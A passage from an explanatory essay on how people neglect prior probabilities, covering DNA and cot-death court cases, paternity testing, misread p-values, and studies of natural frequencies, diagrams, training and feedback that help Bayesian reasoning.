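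In a second experiment, 73 students read that a detective had put the probability of a suspect's guilt at 10% before learning that the suspect had the killer's blood type, which is found in one person in 100. They also read a fallacious argument from each side. The correct posterior is 92%, but the average answer was 28%. Over two thirds of the students accepted the defense argument, 29% accepted the prosecution's, and only 22% rejected both. The results show that people can undervalue a match as well as overvalue it. They may not carry over to jurors, who hear witnesses and deliberate, because the students read short summaries alone.

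### Deen, Adams and Clark

Andrew Deen received a 16-year sentence for three rapes. The Independent reported that the case rested solely on a match between his DNA and semen found on one victim. The jury heard that the chance of someone else matching was one in three million. At that rate, about nine men in the United Kingdom would match. *Probable cause?* (Balding, 1997) explains that prosecution witnesses confused the chance of someone else matching with the chance that Deen was innocent. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in December 1993, partly because of this confusion.

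Denis Adams's 1995 rape trial raised the question of priors directly. His DNA matched, and the prosecution put the probability of a random match at one in 200 million. The defense argued that it could be as high as one in 2 million. The victim did not pick Adams out at an identity parade and said that he didn't look like her attacker, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi.

The statistician Peter Donnelly showed the jury how to use Bayes' theorem to combine the evidence. About 150,000 men aged 18 to 60 lived in the area, and Dawid raises this to 200,000 to allow for an attacker from elsewhere, which gives a prior of one in 200,000. For illustration, Donnelly assumed that the failed identification was nine times as probable if Adams was innocent as if he was guilty, and the alibi twice as probable. Together they divide the odds of guilt by 18.

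| Random-match probability | Guilt after the DNA evidence | Guilt after all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 million | 91% | 36% |
| 1 in 20 million | 99% | 85% |
| 1 in 200 million | 99.9% | 98% |

The jury convicted Adams. In 1996 the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not properly explained what jurors should do if they didn't want to use Bayes' theorem. The court also objected to the theorem itself, which in its view "plunges the Jury into inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity" (*Regina v Adams*). At the retrial, jurors got calculators and a form for entering their own probabilities. They convicted Adams again, and in 1997 the court dismissed his second appeal. The court described such evidence as "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment" (quoted in Aitken and Taroni, 2008, *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*).

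The court had a point, since nobody can measure how often a guilty man's girlfriend would give him an alibi, and putting a number on a guess can make it look like a measurement. But a juror who rejects the formula still has to weigh a figure like one in 200 million against evidence that has no number, so the verdict depends on the prior even if nobody states it in court.

In July 1996, between the two appeals, the court dealt with priors more successfully in *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, a case about a different Adams. It held that the importance of a DNA match depends critically on what else is known about the suspect, so a match means much less if he has a convincing alibi at the other end of England than if he was near the scene. The court suggested telling jurors that perhaps four or five men in the area could have left the stain, that the defendant is one of them, and that they must decide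 on all the evidence whether it was him. This method applies Bayes' theorem using counts, and it already includes a prior because the number of matching men depends on how many men live in the area.

Sally Clark's two baby sons died suddenly, in 1996 and 1998, and the prosecution accused her of murdering them. At her trial in 1999, the paediatrician Roy Meadow put the chance of a cot death, a sudden and unexplained natural death, at 1 in 8,543 for a family like hers. He squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two cot deaths. This assumes that the deaths were independent, but brothers share genes and a home, so one cot death may make another more likely.

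Dawid, an expert for the defense at her first appeal, thinks another mistake was more important. Both boys had died, so the jury needed to compare two explanations. The court had a figure for how rarely two babies in a family die of cot death, but none for how rarely a parent murders two. Multiplying official murder figures in the same crude way gives about 1 in 2 billion. By these numbers, double cot deaths are about 27 times as common as double murders, which makes the probability of murder 3.5%. Dawid doesn't trust either figure, and the calculation leaves out the medical evidence and other natural causes. It still shows that the jury could learn almost nothing about guilt from the 1 in 73 million figure alone.

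The first appeal failed in 2000. The judges accepted that the figure did not help decide whether the deaths were natural, but thought the rest of the case was overwhelming. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) expressed concern that the judges had not examined the expert statistical evidence and had settled for written submissions.

Clark's second appeal succeeded in January 2003, after she had spent more than three years in prison. According to the judgment published by The National Archives, the judges allowed it mainly because a pathologist had failed to disclose test results suggesting that the younger boy might have died of a bacterial infection. They added that the statistics would probably have been a separate ground for allowing the appeal if the lawyers had argued the point fully. They suspected that the figure had greatly influenced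 the jury, though nobody can know how the jury would have voted without it.

### A 50% prior for fathers

In paternity testing, laboratories have openly used equal priors for decades. They calculate the paternity index, a likelihood ratio that measures how many times more probable the genetic results are if the tested man is the father than if a random man is. Many convert it into a "probability of paternity" with a prior of 50%, a method that goes back to a formula the Swedish psychiatrist Erik Essen-Möller published in 1938. If the index is X, the probability is X/(X + 1), so an index of 100 becomes 99%. With a prior of 10% the same index would give 92%, and with a prior of 1% it would give 50%.

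People usually defend the 50% prior in paternity cases by saying that it favors neither the mother nor the man in a civil dispute. It may even be cautious on average, because American laboratories have typically ruled out only about a quarter to a third of the men they test. But it is a poor prior for a man who was abroad at conception, or for one who admits to a long relationship with the mother. It can also be inconsistent, because if a mother names three possible fathers, they can't all have a prior of 50%.

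American courts have objected to the 50% prior most strongly in criminal cases. In *State v. Spann* (1993), a prison officer was accused of having sex with an inmate who became pregnant. An expert put the probability that he was the father at 96.55%, and presented the 50% prior behind it as neutral. New Jersey's Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the jury should have known that the figure depended on this assumption. In *State v. Skipper* (1994), a sexual assault case, the expert converted a paternity index of 3,496 into a 99.97% probability of paternity. Connecticut's Supreme Court held that a 50% prior conflicts with the presumption of innocence. With a prior of one in 1,000, the same index would give 78%.

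Civil courts have been more accepting, with some conditions. In *Plemel v. Walter* (1987), Oregon's Supreme Court required experts who give a probability of paternity to show how it changes with the prior. The Uniform Parentage Act of 2002, a model law for American states, instead sets the prior at 50%. It treats a man as the father if the resulting probability is at least 99% and the paternity index is at least 100, unless other genetic tests show otherwise.

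With modern tests, the prior often makes little difference. Dawid describes a case in which the laboratory had to test the man's relatives because he was unavailable. The likelihood ratio was still 1,303, so even a prior of 5% gives a probability of nearly 99%. Direct tests often give much higher ratios.

### Reporting only the likelihood ratio

Forensic guidance now generally tells experts to leave the prior to the court. In *Fundamentals of Probability and Statistical Evidence in Criminal Proceedings*, a 2010 guide for the Royal Statistical Society, Aitken, Roberts and Jackson advise experts to say how probable the evidence is under each side's account, but generally not how probable either account is. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes adopted the same approach in its 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting. This division of labor makes sense because a DNA analyst has no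 special knowledge of alibis or witnesses.

The main objection is that jurors may turn the ratio into a posterior anyway. "The match is a million times more probable if he left the DNA" sounds a lot like "it is a million times more probable that he left the DNA". The second sentence follows from the first only if the priors are equal.

Judges and journalists make this mistake too. According to a summary by LEAP Legal Software, an Australian appeal court ordered a new murder trial after deciding that the trial judge had confused a likelihood ratio with the probability that some bones were those of the missing wife. In Britain, newspapers reported in effect that James Hanratty, hanged for murder in 1962, was almost certainly guilty, because only one person in 2.5 million shared a DNA profile from the crime. Nobody had yet tested Hanratty's own DNA, so the profile was no more evidence against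 him than against anyone else. DNA later taken from his body matched the profile fully.

Aitken and Taroni still prefer the likelihood ratio, while accepting that jurors and lawyers find it hard to understand. This difficulty is particularly serious in England, where the *Adams* rulings discourage experts from explaining how to combine the ratio with the other evidence. Jurors then receive the ratio without being told to multiply their prior odds by it. Given Thompson and Schumann's results, we also can't assume that confused jurors will always favor the prosecution.

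### What a p-value leaves out

Researchers testing a new drug or theory usually start from a null hypothesis, typically that there is no effect. They calculate the p-value by assuming this hypothesis is true, so the p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. With a flat prior, however, a one-sided p-value can have a Bayesian meaning.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Their studies detect a true effect 80% of the time (80% power), and the researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

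| | Significant | Not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No effect | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 5% of the tests without a real effect are significant, but 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%, are false. Changing the assumptions changes the share of false results:

| Hypotheses that are true | Power | Significant results that are false |
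|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 6% |
| 10% | 80% | 36% |
| 10% | 20% | 69% |
| 1% | 80% | 86% |

The belief that 5% of significant results are false is about right only if roughly half of the tested hypotheses are true. That proportion may be realistic for the final trial of a promising drug, but not for a search through thousands of genes.

The 36% is also an average over all significant results, including those with very small p-values. A p-value just below 5% is much weaker evidence. In a standard two-sided test with 80% power, such a result is only about 2.4 times as probable with a real effect as without one. If the prior probability of a real effect is 10%, the probability that there is no effect after such a result is 79%.

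The error leads researchers to build on findings that aren't real. In the example, if they repeated every significant study with the same power, only about 53% of the repeats would be significant. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, 97% of which had reported significant results. Only about a third of the repeats were significant. In 2017 Valen Johnson and colleagues estimated from these data that over 90% of the hypothesis tests in such research had examined negligible effects, though that estimate depends on their model of which studies get published. Selective reporting would cause failed replications even if everyone understood p-values, but readers who think a significant result is 95% certain to be true won't expect so many of them.

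Many researchers misread p-values. In 2002 Heiko Haller and Stefan Krauss gave 113 people at German psychology departments six false statements about a result with p = 0.01. One was that we know the probability of being wrong if we reject the null hypothesis. That probability is a posterior, but 67% of the researchers and 73% of those who taught statistics accepted the statement. Some may have been thinking of the 5% error rate when the null hypothesis is true, since "the probability of being wrong" can also mean that. Fewer people, 26% of the researchers and 17% of the teachers, accepted the plainer statement that we have found the probability of the null hypothesis.

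More recent work suggests that the problem is widespread. In 2020 Xiao-Kang Lyu and colleagues reported a survey of 1,479 students and researchers in China. Most misinterpreted p-values, whatever their field or seniority, and most were confident in their wrong answers. Textbooks may contribute to the problem. In 2019 Scott Cassidy and colleagues examined 30 introductory psychology textbooks and found that 89% of those that defined or explained statistical significance did so incorrectly. The most common mistake was to describe the p-value as the probability that the result was due to chance. A result is due to chance only if the null hypothesis is true, so students who learn this definition learn the inverse fallacy.

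## What helps people to use the prior?

Someone who knows that P(D|H) is not P(H|D) still has to work out P(H|D). Psychologists and economists have tried to make this easier by rewording problems, drawing diagrams, teaching a method and letting people learn from experience. Rewording helps immediately, but only with the reworded problem. An hour or two of teaching can still help months later, especially if people learn to count cases. People learn slowly from feedback unless something makes them doubt their first answer.

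### Counts that already contain the prior

The best-tested remedy is to state a problem in natural frequencies, which are whole-number counts from a single population. Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, give an example about screening for Down's syndrome in pregnancy, with numbers that are only for illustration. Suppose that 5% of babies have the condition, and that the test is positive for 80% of them and for 20% of the others. The conversion takes four steps:

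1. Imagine 100 pregnancies.
2. Divide them using the base rate, which gives 5 babies with the condition and 95 without.
3. Divide each group by test result. 80% of 5 is 4 true positives, and 20% of 95 is 19 false positives.
4. Divide the true positives by all the positives, which gives 4/23, or 17%.

The counts already include the base rate, so someone who receives the 4 and the 19 can forget about the 5%.

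Counts help only if they keep the two groups in their real proportions. Counts such as "80 of every 100 babies with the condition and 20 of every 100 without it" lead to the equal-prior answer, 80%. Johnson and Tubau note that researchers who disagree about why natural frequencies help still agree that counts like these are not much better than percentages.

In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's experiments, people solved nearly 50% of the problems when the information was in natural frequencies and 16% when it was in probabilities. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reworded the Boston disease question using frequencies, and 72% of people got it right, compared with 18% of the doctors who had answered the original. But the new version also stated that the test detects every case, which the original left out, so the frequencies may not explain all of the improvement.

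Across many studies the gains are smaller. The table shows average results from a 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, which *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* and Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, both cite:

| How the problem gives the numbers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | 4% |
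| Probabilities and a diagram | 26% |
| Natural frequencies | 24% |
| Natural frequencies and a diagram | 47% |
| Natural frequencies, short version | 36% |

Natural frequencies help a lot, but problems that use them are still not easy. The short version of the mammogram problem gives the number of women out of every 1,000 who test positive (103) and the number who have cancer and test positive (8). People only have to pick the right two numbers to get the answer, 8 out of 103, yet nearly two thirds of answers to such problems are wrong.

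Natural frequencies may also help some people more than others. Brase and Hill describe a study by Gretchen Chapman and Jingjing Liu in which only people who were good with numbers benefited from them. They may therefore be less useful for explaining test results to the patients who find percentages hardest.

### Frequencies or visible sets?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that people reason better with natural frequencies because human minds evolved to learn from events one at a time. They compared the mind to a calculator that works with Arabic numerals but not Roman ones. Cosmides and Tooby went further and proposed that people have a specialized mechanism for reasoning about frequencies.

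Other psychologists think the benefit comes from showing how the sets nest. The 4 true positives are part of the 23 positives, which are part of the 100 pregnancies. This is harder to see with percentages because the 80% and the 20% are shares of different groups. If they are right, anything that shows the sets clearly should help, even without frequencies.

Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez tested whether people need frequencies by giving them problems about a single patient's "chances", such as 4 chances in 100 of being ill and testing positive. People did well, which seemed to show that frequencies aren't necessary. Gary Brase objected that people may read "4 chances in 100" as a frequency anyway. He gave people similar problems and asked how they had understood the numbers. Everyone saw the same text, but those who had thought of frequencies did better than those who had thought of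 probabilities. This supports the frequency account, but people chose their own interpretation, so those who were better at such problems may have been more likely to think of frequencies.

Experiments with pictures have given conflicting results. Brase found that rows of icons, one for each person, helped much more than overlapping circles, and that circles with dots inside them fell in between. This also favors frequencies, since people can count the icons. But when Miroslav Sirota and colleagues kept the type of diagram the same and made the icons more realistic, people did no better.

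The two accounts may be hard to separate because natural frequencies both reveal the sets and simplify the arithmetic, as Johnson and Tubau point out. Natural frequencies may also draw attention to the healthy people who test positive, as the attention-based account of the cab problem would suggest. But people can do well without frequencies if the sets are clear enough. In a study by Kunzelmann and colleagues, advanced medical students solved 73% of problems using a diagram labeled with probabilities, compared with 80% using the same diagram labeled with natural frequencies. The diagrams contained all the necessary numbers, so the task was easier than the usual word problem.

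### Which diagrams help?

The simplest diagram is a tree that starts with 1,000 women, splits into 10 with cancer and 990 without, and then splits each group by test result. It follows the same steps as the conversion to natural frequencies. Its weakness is that the 8 true positives and the 95 false positives end up on different branches, and the reader has to realize that they need to add them together.

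A double tree, the diagram in the medical students' study, solves this by joining the branches again below, into 103 women who test positive and 897 who test negative. Lines connect the 8 women who have cancer and test positive to the 10 with cancer above and the 103 who test positive below. The likelihood is 8 out of 10, and the posterior is 8 out of 103.

A unit square represents the same information using areas. In the Down's syndrome example, the column for Down's syndrome takes up 5% of the width and the other column takes up 95%. Shading 80% of the first column and 20% of the second marks the positive tests, and the posterior is the first column's share of the shaded area. Because the first column is so narrow, it is easy to see that most positives are false. With a prior of 0.1%, though, that column would be almost too thin to see.

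*Analyzing and supporting mental representations and strategies in solving Bayesian problems* argues that a picture helps only if it matches the nested structure of the problem. A good picture can help even young children. When Gigerenzer and colleagues showed natural frequencies as rows of icons, most fourth graders found the exact answer.

The best format also depends on the question. Stegmüller and colleagues asked people for a joint probability, the probability that a woman has cancer and also tests positive. People often did better with probabilities than with natural frequencies, because some displays already showed the answer as a single probability, while people given frequencies still had to combine them.

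### How long does teaching last?

Rewriting a problem helps the reader only with that problem. The next one will probably come in percentages, so people have to learn to do the conversion themselves.

Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer compared two ways of teaching people to use the prior, in sessions of one to two hours. Some learned to put probabilities into Bayes' theorem, and others learned to turn them into counts with a grid or tree. Stephanie Kurzenhäuser and Ulrich Hoffrage made a similar comparison in a one-hour class for medical students. Before the teaching, almost nobody in either study could solve problems that require a prior.

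| Study and method | Correct soon afterward | Correct later |
|---|---|---|
| Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, formula | About 60% | About 20% after five weeks |
| Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, counts | 75–90% | Still high after five weeks |
| Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage, formula | – | 16% after two months |
| Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage, counts | – | 47% after two months |

Mandel adds that in one of Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's experiments, people who had learned to use counts did as well after three months as they had right after the lesson. Counts therefore seem easier to remember than the formula, but people can remember the formula if they have a reason to. When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer offered a reward, the formula group stayed at about 70%, and some said in interviews that they had practiced.

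The advantage of counts also depends on what people already know. Kim and colleagues taught medical students in South Korea to use either frequency trees or the formula, and about 86% of answers were correct afterward with both methods. Students new to the subject gained more from trees, while those who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it. Steib and colleagues tested four computer-based courses with 515 law and medical students. Every course helped, but students who were already good at mathematics gained more. The double tree helped students at all levels, while the unit square was more demanding.

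In teaching too, the wording may matter less than the structure. Sirota and colleagues taught one group with frequencies and another with chances, using diagrams for both. Between 64% and 74% of answers were correct right afterward and about 55% were correct a week later, with no sign of a difference between the groups.

Some of this learning carries over to new problems. What people learned from both of Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's methods did, and Hoffrage and colleagues found that after a short lesson on natural frequencies in simple problems, people solved 73% to 81% of harder ones, such as those with several test results. But these were written problems that supplied every number. Learning to draw a tree wouldn't have helped the American practitioners who thought that 5% of their low-risk patients had breast cancer, because they would have started the tree with the wrong number.

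Mandel also gave the trainee intelligence analysts a brief lesson on frequency trees and then a second set of problems like the first. After the lesson, their probabilities for the two possible groups summed to closer to 100% and were nearer to the answers given by Bayes' theorem. The analysts were also more likely to choose the group they had given the higher probability.

This is encouraging, but the second test came right after the lesson, and there was no untrained group to show how much people improve just by practicing. The analysts may have learned to stop repeating the likelihood, as the people in Wolfe's training experiment did. But the two groups in the problems were equally large, so the trial couldn't show whether the analysts would use a prior that wasn't 50%.

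### Why experience often fails to correct the error

In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022) tested whether people notice that their answers are wrong when they repeatedly see how things turn out. Participants faced the same problem for 200 rounds. In each round, a computer picked a project that had a 15% chance of being a success, and a test classified it correctly 80% of the time. Participants gave the probability of success after a positive test and after a negative one, and then saw the test result and whether the project was a success. All the earlier results stayed on the screen. The numbers are the same as in the cab problem, so the correct answer after a positive test is 41%.

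Among the 64 students who knew the prior and the test's accuracy, 56% at first ignored the prior completely. The average answer after a positive test was 64% in the first round and still 54% after 200 rounds. By then, most students either gave nearly correct answers or still nearly ignored the prior.

Another 64 students saw the same kind of results without being told the prior or the accuracy. They could only guess at first, but they ended up at 46%, closer to the correct answer than the students who had known everything they needed from the start. To find out why, Esponda and colleagues ran more versions:

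| Version | Average answer after 200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Given the prior and accuracy | 54% |
| Not given them | 46% |
| Given them, and told that their first answers were wrong | 42% |
| Given them, with past results summarized in a table | 44% |
| Not given them, with past results summarized in a table | 41% |

Telling people that they had made a mistake worked very well, even without saying what it was. This suggests that the numbers had made people too confident in their first answers. The version of the experiment with this message ran at a different university, but first-round answers were similar at both.

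Overconfidence also made people pay less attention. In another version, participants could lock in their answers at any time and stop looking at results, although this didn't let them leave early. Only half of those who knew the prior and accuracy chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who didn't.

The researchers used a simple model to separate the two effects. It treats a person's final answer as a weighted average of their first answer and the share of successes they saw:

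final answer = (η × first answer + σn × observed share) / (η + σn)

Here n is the number of positive tests people saw, σ is the fraction of those results they took in, and η is the weight they gave their first answer, measured in test results. For people who knew the prior and accuracy, η was an estimated 4.2 and σ 0.10. They saw about 58 positive tests on average but learned as if they had seen 6. With a first answer of 64% and an observed share of 41%, the formula gives 51%, a little below the actual 54%. For people who didn't know the numbers, η was an estimated 2.2 and σ 0.18. The researchers attribute about half of the difference between the groups in the last round to confidence and half to attention.

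Hiding the prior rarely makes sense outside a laboratory, because people would need dozens of cases with known outcomes to make up for the missing prior. It is more practical to summarize past results, as a clinic could by telling its doctors how many of last year's positive mammograms turned out to be cancer. That gives them the posterior as a natural frequency.

People can copy a number from such a summary without understanding why their first answer was wrong, so Esponda and colleagues showed both of the original groups clear summaries and then gave everyone a new problem, with a prior of 95% and a test accuracy of 85%. After a negative test, the correct probability of success was 77%, and ignoring the prior would give 15%. Students who had known the numbers in the first problem were now closer to correct, answering 41% on average, compared with 30% for the others. About 13% of them got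 both answers right, compared with 2% of the others. Having made the mistake and seen it corrected helped some of them with new numbers, but most were still far from the correct answers.

Dong, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, describe a planned replication that adds a version with successes, neutral projects and failures, which have an 80%, 45% and 15% chance of a positive test, respectively. They expect some people to start from these likelihoods, notice that they add up to 140%, and scale them down to 57%, 32% and 11%. Equal priors would give the same answers, so a person could reach them without thinking about priors.

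### Presenting the prior as a second test

A prior can also be presented as evidence. In the original version, the same project has a 15% chance of success before a test that is right 80% of the time gives a positive result. In the new version, success and failure are equally likely at first, and the test is still positive, but a second test, which is right 85% of the time, predicts failure. The second result changes the odds of success from 1:1 to 15:85, the same as the original prior odds, so the project's chance of success after both tests is still 41%.

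In *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, Agranov and Reshidi (2026) gave these versions and a harder pair to separate groups of about 100 Americans online. Each person answered for 20 rounds. The table shows the average answers.

| How people got the information | Prior or test of 85%, test of 80% | Prior or test of 95%, test of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| A prior, then one test | 64% | 62% |
| Two tests at the same time | 42% | 33% |
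| Two tests, the more accurate one first | 61% | 64% |
| Two tests, the more accurate one last | 32% | 25% |
| Correct answer | 41% | 23% |

When both tests arrived together, the average answer to the easier problem was almost exactly right from the first round. But turning the prior into a test had almost no effect when that test came first. People gave too much weight to whichever test came last. In an earlier draft, Agranov and Reshidi (2024) show that individual answers clustered around the accuracy of the latest test in every version except the one where both tests arrived together.

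The easier problem may also make people look better at using the prior than they are. When two tests disagree and are almost equally accurate, even someone who can't do the calculation can guess that the answer is slightly below 50%. Subtracting the 5-point difference in accuracy from 50% gives 45%, close to the correct 41%. In the harder problem, the same rule gives 40%, but the correct answer is 23%. The average answer of 33% was between the two, so people understood more than this rule, but not enough. A test equivalent to a base rate of 1% would have to be right 99% of the time, which is more extreme than anything in the experiment.

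The experiment also seems to show that people reason correctly when the prior really is 50%. In the versions where the tests came one after the other, people gave an answer after the first test alone, and the median answer was exactly right every time. In one version the correct probability of success was 5%, and about three quarters of the answers were exactly 5%.

But these tests were equally accurate for successes and failures, like the witness in the cab problem. Anyone who repeated the stated accuracy, or subtracted it from 100% when the test predicted failure, would get the right answer without using the prior. Villejoubert and Mandel's problems, which also had equal priors but used likelihoods such as 80% and 40%, are a better check, and most people got them wrong.

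### A short procedure

For someone who has to do the calculation without a diagram, the odds form is convenient. Here it is with the Down's syndrome example:

1. List the hypotheses. Here the baby either has the condition or doesn't.
2. Write down the prior odds before looking at the test result. A base rate of 5% means odds of 5 to 95.
3. Multiply by the likelihood ratio. The test is positive for 80% of babies with the condition and 20% of those without, so the ratio is 4 and the odds become 20 to 95.
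4. Convert back to a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of both. 20/115 is 17%, the same as 4 out of 23.

Leaving out the second step would give 80%. If the prior is uncertain, it helps to do the calculation twice, with the lowest and highest plausible values.

Odds are also more practical than a tree when there are many test results. A tree for ten different tests would end in 2,048 counts, and one for twenty would end in over 2 million. With odds, each test adds only one multiplication, as long as the tests' errors are independent.

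With more than two hypotheses, you multiply each prior by its likelihood and divide each product by the total. In Dong and colleagues' planned experiment, 10 of every 100 projects succeed, 25 are neutral and 65 fail. The likelihoods of a positive test are 80%, 45% and 15%. After a positive test, the products are 10 × 80, 25 × 45 and 65 × 15, or 800, 1,125 and 975. Dividing each by their total, 2,900, gives probabilities of 28%, 39% and 34%. Success is the least probable of the three, although it has the highest likelihood and someone who assumed equal priors would give it a probability of 57%.
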